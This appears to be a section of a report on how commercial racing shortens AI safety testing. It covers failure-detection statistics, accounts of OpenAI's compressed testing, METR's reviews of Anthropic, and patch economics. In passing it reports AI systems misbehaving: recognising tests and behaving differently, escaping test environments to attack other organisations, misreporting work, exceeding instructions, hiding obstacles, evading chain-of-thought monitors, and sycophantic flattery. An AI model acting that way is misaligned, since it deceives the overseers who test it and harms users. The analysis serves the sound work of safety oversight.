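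Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom Choi and colleagues cite, argue that the data feedback loop may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping. Both conditions seem plausible for common tasks. A developer that has seen a million requests to shorten an email probably learns little from the next million. The loop should be stronger in specialised work where one firm has most of the records.

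#### What happened to OpenAI's lead

The early market for chatbots offers a rough test. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That year ChatGPT took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent. Google, which entered the market later, took 7 per cent, even though its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models.

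OpenAI's technical lead did not last. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users compare two models' answers. OpenAI's best model had about a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's in such a comparison, and about a 58 per cent chance of beating Anthropic's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached the top three 17 months after its founding. But OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its being first.

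That explanation is reasonable but hard to prove from one case. OpenAI also had a famous product and a partner that could offer its models to millions of office workers, so it might have done well even if it had released a few months later. The two-firm example leaves out these advantages because it varies only the release date.

The figures don't give a usable value of k either. A share of 69 per cent for OpenAI and Microsoft together would fall in the range where fear may or may not start a race. If Google is counted as the only rival, the same sales amount to about 91 per cent, which would make a race certain. Neither number comes from comparing two similar models released one testing period apart. Both are also from 2023, and a market in which 16 labs can catch up within two years may look different by now.

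A large market share may also be worth less than the example assumes. Korinek and Vipra describe competition in 2024 as so fierce that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. A firm that keeps 80 per cent of such a market earns little profit for now. Korinek and Vipra argue that firms accept thin margins because investors expect enormous rewards later, and each firm wants to be the established supplier when those rewards arrive.

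The leaderboard also resembles the case that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous, in which every team can see how close its rivals are. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after another model took first place, including after Google DeepMind overtook it in August 2024. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to rivals, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI shortened any tests, since a company can also hold a finished and tested model until it needs one.

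Falling behind can change how a firm releases a model as well as when. Meta was late to large language models, and its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly weaker than the best. Korinek and Vipra think that giving the model away was the only way for Meta to matter in the market. It also suited a company that earns its money from ads. Free models help customers and make it harder for a leader to lock them in, but Korinek and Vipra warn that open release of highly capable models may at some point carry safety risks. Releasing an open model early is also more dangerous than releasing early in the two-firm example, because the developer cannot recall the weights.

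In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, reducing the number of competitors by merging teams lowers the risk. However, Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI becomes able to do most work, the few firms that control it could gain unprecedented economic and political power. Competition policy and safety policy can therefore conflict.

### An advantage that firms only believe in

Firms choose a release date based on the advantage they expect, which may differ from the actual advantage. Suppose the true value of k is 0.6 but both firms think it is 0.8. Both release immediately and earn 0.34, although waiting was the best choice for each. Because they release together, neither gets a head start, so they never observe what one is worth and don't discover their mistake.

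No one has measured this gap for AI developers as Hill and Stein did for scientists. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists have to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal publishes them, and the archive keeps each deposit hidden for some months. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had finished the same structure without knowing about each other, and compare the team that came out first with the team that was "scooped".

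They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losers' papers were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, but they were 20 per cent less likely to reach a top-ten journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations. It was hard to predict the winner from the teams' reputation or experience, so the gap probably reflects the order of publication more than the quality of the teams.

Hill and Stein then asked 915 active structural biologists what they expected:

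| | Scientists' estimate | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 66% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The scientists overestimated both how likely they were to lose and how much losing would hurt them. In the data, the winner received about 56 per cent of the two papers' citations, but the scientists expected a share of about 71 per cent. In the two-firm example, both firms would wait if k were the measured share, but a race could start if k were the share the scientists expected.

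The result concerns citations rather than sales, and AI companies have more staff to study their markets than a biology lab does, as well as investors who ask why a rival launched first. It still matters for AI because experienced people misjudged the penalty for coming second in their own field by a factor of almost three. A developer's sincere claim that it can't delay a release is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

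### Measured effects of racing on quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 protein structures from the same archive, each the first of its kind, to test whether races lower the quality of the work. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality does not depend on a reviewer's opinion or on how interesting the protein is.

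Hill and Stein first estimated how much attention each structure was likely to attract by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Promising protein structures were more than 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, though the chance was still only about one in ten. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years. But these structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large gap.

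The greater difficulty of solving some proteins seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. It also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so it did not arise just because careless scientists choose fashionable topics. In that comparison, the difference in speed was too uncertain to rely on.

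Hill and Stein's best check compares other scientists with publicly funded structural genomics groups, which have less reason to race. These groups aim to map as many proteins as possible, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for everyone else. The quality of the work was about equal for unpromising proteins, but the scientists who competed for credit did worse work on promising ones. Hill and Stein attribute a quality drop of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, along with a loss of more than four months of working time. They regard this as a cautious estimate, since the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

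In an experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Some were told that a rival was very probably doing the same work, and others that nobody was. Those with a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 3.4 per cent overall and 5 to 10 per cent for the most demanding ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Surveys in other sciences, which drew 8,237 complete responses from nearly 100,000 invitations, produced broadly similar results.

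Competition cut the planned time by about a third but barely changed the list of checks. People in a hurry may keep every item on the list and do each one less thoroughly. A system card could likewise list the usual tests even if they were rushed, so a buyer judging the release date would also want to know how long the tests took and how that compares with the previous model.

Racing in biology had practical consequences. About 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside the genomics groups were not sharp enough to meet a common standard for drug design. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running new experiments that cost about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

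These results show that competition can lower quality in skilled technical work, even among people who care about their reputations. They don't measure the size of the effect for foundation models. A protein structure has one right answer and an objective score, and neither exists for the safety of a general-purpose model. Biologists also race for credit, and their rivals' progress is secret. The most important difference may be who is harmed. A poor structure mainly wastes the time and money of other scientists, who can find the flaw by checking its published score. A rushed model could lead to a patient receiving the wrong dose, and the patient would have no such score to check.

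## Testing the model in the time allowed

How much a developer loses by ending its tests sooner depends largely on how rare the failures are.

### How many trials it takes to see a failure

Suppose a model fails in some way with probability p in each conversation, and testers hold n separate conversations with it. The chance that they never see the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so testers need about 3/p conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. They need about 3,000 conversations for a failure that occurs once in 1,000, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million.

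The table gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once.

| Test conversations | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A developer that runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations. If 1.2 billion people then each had one conversation a week with the model, the failure would occur about 1,200 times a week.

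The rule also works in reverse. If testers hold n conversations and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A report of no failures therefore means little without the number of conversations. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, it drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had a model search them for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including something that occurs in one transcript in 333, but would usually miss something ten times rarer.

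The time available matters most when people do the testing. Twenty testers who each hold 100 conversations a day complete 10,000 in a working week, enough to catch a failure that occurs once in about 3,300 conversations. In six months they complete about 260,000, enough to catch a failure that occurs once in about 87,000.

Good testers improve on these odds by choosing prompts that are more likely than random ones to cause failures. If their prompts make a one-in-a-million failure 100 times more likely, 30,000 conversations are enough. But they need time to learn which prompts work on a new model, and their results no longer measure how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

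All this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, testers need ten times as many conversations. If it recognises every test and behaves well in them all, no number of conversations is enough, and an extra month of the same tests would not help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

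### Estimating how dangerous a model can be

For some risks, the frequency of a failure matters less than the worst thing the model can do. A developer checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon, for example, needs to find the model's highest level of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and assume that tests can understate a model's danger but never overstate it, so the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test reveals.

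If a model's true level is y and the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance that they reveal a level of at least t is 1 − e^(−k(y − t)). For example, if the true level is 6 and the developer has promised extra safeguards at level 5, the chance that the tests show the model has reached level 5 is 1 − e^(−k).

| Sensitivity of the tests (k) | Chance of noticing that the model has passed level 5 | Average underestimate |
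|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.9 |

If the schedule halves the tests' sensitivity, the average error roughly doubles, and the error always makes the model look safer than it is. The developer may then sincerely but wrongly report that its model is below the threshold.

Bova and colleagues say tests lag behind the danger for two main reasons, competition between developers and uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow. Competition can keep developers from building good tests or from acting on the results. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how the damage would occur but not how much has occurred.

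### Work that computers cannot speed up

A developer with enough computing power can run 3 million short conversations at once. A six-month test made up of such conversations might therefore be done in a day with no loss, but other work is harder to speed up.

People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes research in which Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A single-question test cannot catch this. Models that work alone on long tasks pose a similar problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current models can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Each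 attempt takes far longer than a single answer, so fewer fit into a short testing period.

People also have to read the results. If an automated grader flags one conversation in 100, a run of 260,000 conversations leaves 2,600 to check. One person reading 50 a day would need 52 working days, and a team of ten would need just over a working week. A developer that allows a week in total must either hire more readers or rely on the grader alone.

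Even a six-month test would miss some harms. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) point to dependence on an AI companion and the loss of skills that people hand over to a model, which both develop over months of use. Developers can find these harms only by monitoring the model after release. Yet Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for such monitoring. They also argue that competition shortens the time developers allow for adversarial testing, though they infer this from the companies' incentives and do not measure testing times.

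### Reported testing periods at OpenAI

The best-known reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI, and most of them come from current or former staff who spoke to journalists.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, holding back the full version at first. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, describes this as a general precaution, because OpenAI did not know what effect text generated on demand would have. He considers the worry reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Nobody can tell from that outcome whether the delay prevented anything. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it did not yet sell access to its models.

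GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through six months of testing, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Critics have since measured later models against that figure, but it is a rough standard. Six months of safety work can include repairs, retests and waiting for results, so the figure does not mean that people tested GPT-4 every day.

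#### GPT-4o in one week

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Its leaders had set the launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through new tests to meet it, three people told the Washington Post (the story also ran in the Sun Journal). OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then completed them in one week, despite complaints from employees. Florida's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

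The week covered only one part of OpenAI's checks on the model, the tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A representative of the team that ran these tests said that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had done practice runs and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

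The team and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its launch date.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, although the launch had been stressful. Held added that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and nobody has shown that a second week of testing would have revealed a danger. But OpenAI did set the launch date first and fit the tests to it, which even the team's representative called "just not the best way to do it".

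#### o3 in days

Less than a year after Held's promise, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, OpenAI's next major model. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this "reckless" and said more capable models needed more caution. Sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

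The report also identified tests that OpenAI had skipped. The company had committed to fine-tuning its models for some misuse tests, which means training them further on data from a specialised field such as biology to see what a determined misuser could get out of them. This requires custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", or intermediate versions, instead of the model it would release.

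OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then head of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI noted that no standard required fine-tuning.

The six months and the few days are hard to compare because the first figure covers a whole testing programme, while the second covers the time that particular testers had. A programme made up of many short assignments could last for months. The missing fine-tuning tests are better evidence that testing was cut, because automation can make tests faster but doesn't make up for tests that weren't run.

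#### The 2026 emails

In September 2026 the New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next carried the full text.

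OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI took all safety concerns seriously, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

Unlike the earlier reports, this one rests partly on messages that the journalists saw, and it shows executives giving the release schedule as their reason. But the complaint was about supervision during the tests, not how many there were or how long they lasted. An investigator could connect the executives' answer to the attacks only by showing that the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught the models in time. The concern about monitoring was well founded, because a later review at OpenAI found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed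 when it happened.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. Haste at OpenAI therefore cannot fully explain these incidents, though all four companies may have been hurrying.

A more senior critic went public in October. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson criticizes the company's culture but gives no testing times that outsiders could compare.

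#### A model that waited

Anthropic's Mythos models are the main recent example of a developer delaying a release. The company had the first of them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In an account that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that releasing immediately would have made more economic sense and that Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's safety decisions have been costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

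Anthropic's delay of Mythos shows that commercial pressure does not always make a firm rush a release. It is weaker evidence about testing, since Anthropic spent the time building safeguards and letting selected partners repair their software. A developer with a lead of several months can also wait without falling behind, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if a rival had been only a week behind.

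### What outside evaluators had time to check

Outside evaluators could provide better evidence than anonymous staff, since they can compare developers and put their names to their findings. The time they get varies widely. The o3 testers had days. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, had a four-week assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March. Apollo Research will have four months inside OpenAI under the agreement it signed in November.

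These figures measure different things, so access may not be improving as much as they suggest. Only the o3 testers were working towards a launch. In its pilot, METR looked at four companies at once and did not decide whether any model was ready for release.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports give a more consistent measure, because they show how long an independent opinion takes to reach the public.

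| What METR reviewed | Publication of the review |
|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, version of 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | 8 May 2026 |
| Section on misalignment in the August 2026 risk report | 20 October 2026 |
| Section on automated research in the August 2026 risk report | 5 November 2026 |

METR's quickest review, of the sabotage report, took a month (METR, 2026). Its review of the February risk report took more than two (METR, 2026). The last review covered models as they stood on 15 July, and its conclusions arrived 16 weeks after that date. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1. Reviews this late can improve the next decision, but a hospital choosing a model on release day cannot use them.

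The October review was also limited in what it could check. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that it left open the possibility that a model was pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The review shows that a company can publish a long, detailed report and reach a plausible conclusion without having the evidence to support it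 firmly, though it does not show that Anthropic hurried.

METR had much more access for its November work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One would expect this kind of disagreement near a threshold from the equations of Bova and colleagues, although the evidence here was also open to several readings.

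Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Competition can therefore limit what the public learns about a test as well as the time available for it.

Anthropic has since given six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees, with company laptops and office space, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported. Anthropic can no longer block METR's publications. It may remove some kinds of information from them, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's permission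 to publish. If such a group stays silent after a release, an outsider can't tell whether it found nothing or wasn't allowed to publish what it found.

The date of a system card matters too. A card published weeks after a release comes too late for the first buyers, and it may report tests that the developer ran only after the launch. Without a card, buyers have to rely on the developer's word. But publishing a card on time proves little by itself. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI published its safety reports with each major launch, yet he resigned because he thought the company was not careful enough.

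### Shorter testing or more efficient testing

An outsider cannot tell from a test's length whether it was rushed or efficient. The 3/p rule depends on the number of trials, so a developer can run the same trials on more computers and finish sooner without weakening the test. OpenAI's reply about o3 could be true of every test it automated.

Outsiders can tell an efficiency gain from a cut when the developer discloses how it used the time. The GPT-4o release involved both. The practice runs and the evaluators on standby were efficiency gains because they saved time without removing any tests. The Safety Advisory Group's short deadline was a cut because it gave members less time to think about the results.

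A buyer can compare two system cards from the same developer to see whether a shorter testing period was also less informative. A shorter period is good news if the new model went through the same kinds of test, with at least as many trials and as much human review. If the developer added quick tests and dropped the slow ones, it probably saved time by learning less. A higher number of tests can hide this, since 100 multiple-choice quizzes cost less than one trial with human volunteers.

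The most convincing evidence would be the share of serious failures that a developer catches before release. If that share held steady as testing periods shrank, the tests would have become more efficient. But outsiders seldom learn about the failures a developer caught, and failures that reach users may go unreported. Each new model can also do more than the last and may attract more users, so failures after release could rise even if the tests were as good as before.

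More time also doesn't help when nobody has invented a good test, unless the developer spends that time inventing one. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 measured whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability in this test and had little confidence in the result. Mowshowitz noted that the company had no alternative test. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down.

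### Signs of rushed testing

Each of the signs below can have an innocent explanation, so a buyer should ask the developer about it before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The developer set the launch date before testing began | It had a tested version to fall back on |
| A slow test from the previous system card is missing | The test had become unsafe to run or no longer gave useful results |
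| The results come from an intermediate version | The final version is nearly identical, and the developer repeated the main tests on it |
| The card gives scores but no number of trials or margin of error | The developer has the figures and will supply them |
| A test was inconclusive and the developer released the model anyway | Other evidence pointed clearly to a low risk |
| Outside evaluators had only days, or cannot publish freely | They had already studied a very similar model |
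| The system card is late or missing | The release is a minor update to a model with a full card |
| Staff who ran the tests say they had too little time | They disagree with the company about how much testing is enough |

A missing test is often the easiest sign to check, because the buyer needs only the two cards, but it can mislead. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, after incidents of its own. If those tests are missing, the reason may be caution.

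The number of trials is worth asking for even when nothing else looks wrong. If a card reports no dangerous errors in 5,000 medical conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. A hospital that uses the model to draft discharge letters for 20,000 patients a year should then prepare for up to 12 dangerous letters a year and have enough doctors checking the drafts to catch them.

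## Fixing the defects that testing finds

A test protects users only if the developer acts on the result. In the equations of Choi and colleagues, the developer always does, because it never sells a model that its test has shown to be unsafe. Real developers that know of a defect have more options. They can delay the release and repair the model, restrict who uses it or for what, release it with a warning, or release it and repair it later.

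Suppose testers find that a new model drops the decimal point from a drug dose in one discharge letter in 100,000. Hospitals would use it for 2 million letters a month, so 20 letters a month would be dangerous. A repair would take two months. A filter that blocks medical work would let 5 per cent of that work through. If the developer issued a warning instead, doctors would check every letter and catch three-quarters of the errors.

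| Choice | Cost to the developer | Cost to users | Dangerous letters that reach patients before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and repair | Two months of profit from all customers | Everyone waits for the new model | 0 |
| Restrict access | Two months of profit from hospitals, plus the filter | Hospitals wait | 2 |
| Release with a warning | A few lost customers | Doctors spend time checking | 10 |
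| Release and repair later | Almost nothing until the repair | Patients bear the full risk | 40 |

The warning costs the developer little, but if each check takes a minute, hospitals spend about 33,000 hours a month on them. Restricting access is the best compromise because the defect matters mainly in medicine and the developer can keep selling to everyone else. Restricting access would work less well for a model that misreports its own work, since that could cause harm in any field.

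### Why selling first can pay

Software firms faced this decision long before foundation models existed. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a firm that chooses how early to release a product with bugs and how much to spend on fixing them afterwards. In the 2006 journal version, they attribute the temptation to release early to the cost of patches. The firm pays for a patch once, however many customers it has, so repairing an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing, just as making one does.

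Suppose delaying a release by a month to remove a bug costs a firm $40 of profit per customer. Recalling a physical product would cost $100 per customer, while patching software would cost $1 million in total.

| Customers | Profit lost by waiting | Cost of a recall | Cost of a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 100,000 | $4 million | $10 million | $1 million |
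| 1,000,000 | $40 million | $100 million | $1 million |

The maker of the physical product should always fix defects before release. Once the software firm has more than 25,000 customers, it earns more by releasing first and fixing defects later, and this incentive grows with the size of the market.

In Arora and colleagues' model, a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In the example, suppose a month's earlier use is worth $30 to each customer beyond what they pay, and the bug costs each customer $10. With 20,000 customers, the firm would gain only $0.8 million from selling early, so it would not pay $1 million for a patch. But the firm and its customers together would gain $1.2 million before paying for the patch, so the early release would be better for society.

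Releasing a model before fixing a bug can benefit the firm and its customers but do more harm than good overall if the bug hurts other people. For example, a firm with 100,000 customers might make $3 million more by releasing early, while its customers gain $2 million. If the bug does $20 million of harm to other people, the early release causes a net loss of $15 million, but the firm still profits from it.

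In the 2003 version, which adds a rival, the firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and the firm spends more on patches.

### Where models differ from ordinary software

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install a patch. In that respect, AI developers should find "sell first, fix later" even more tempting than software firms did.

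Repairing the model itself is harder. Engineers have to train it further because there is no faulty line of code to correct, and this training can change behaviour they meant to leave alone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives an example from tests of how well the model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. The "thinking" version did better than its predecessor, but the "instant" version did worse. OpenAI attributed some of the drop to grading errors. The rest was a real decline on some requests about illicit activity, which OpenAI said it would "investigate for future updates". It released the model with this defect, which it disclosed.

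A repair may therefore exchange one defect for another, which makes the $1 million patch in the example a larger and less predictable expense.

Filters and monitoring let a firm avoid retraining a model, but they cost money every time someone uses it. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, at "significant compute cost". Like the cost of a recall, this cost grows with the number of customers, which weakens the financial case for selling first and fixing defects later.

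None of this helps much once people have downloaded the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch, and filters on its own computers do not protect a copy that runs elsewhere. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, said that a company hosting such a model itself needs to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best performer. A developer of downloadable models should therefore repair more defects before release than one that hosts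 its models, although it may bear no more of the harm if it doesn't.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

In April 2025, almost a year after the hurried launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

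The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra training signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the flattery worse.

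OpenAI had several chances to notice before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

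The testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but mainly to track progress.

The update had good scores, but a few experts felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

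The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The repair was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days exposed a great many of them to the defect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

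OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account, so the episode is poor evidence of a race. Waiting would probably have done the company little harm, since customers already had a working version of GPT-4o. The episode is better evidence that customer satisfaction can be a misleading measure of safety. The trial users were the people the model was flattering, and a defect that pleases customers may raise a product's ratings before it harms anyone.

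OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials went well. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with that promise. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story. But it also misreported its work, exceeded its instructions, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

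The two results may be connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist. Customers immediately notice the annoyance of a model that stops at every obstacle, so commercial pressure may push developers towards one that never stops. Such a model may bypass an obstacle that someone put there for a reason.

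OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. It decided to work on the safety of later models instead of repairing this one. OpenAI lost less by cancelling than it might have, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. A developer that releases models this often can skip one without a long gap between releases. The decision also followed a summer of widely reported incidents with AI agents, so another failure could have especially damaged OpenAI's reputation.

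Shelving a model protects customers but leaves some risk to outsiders. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI had never planned to release. Jain said, as Rai reported, that the company's bar is particularly high for models that reach users.

GPT-6.2 Astra also had known shortcomings. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. OpenAI had found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

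OpenAI combined several of the four choices. It repaired part of the jailbreak problem before release and restricted the version with fewer refusals on cybersecurity to a small, separately approved group. It disclosed the omitted obstacles in the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A software company that builds on the model directly may have to write and test such instructions itself.

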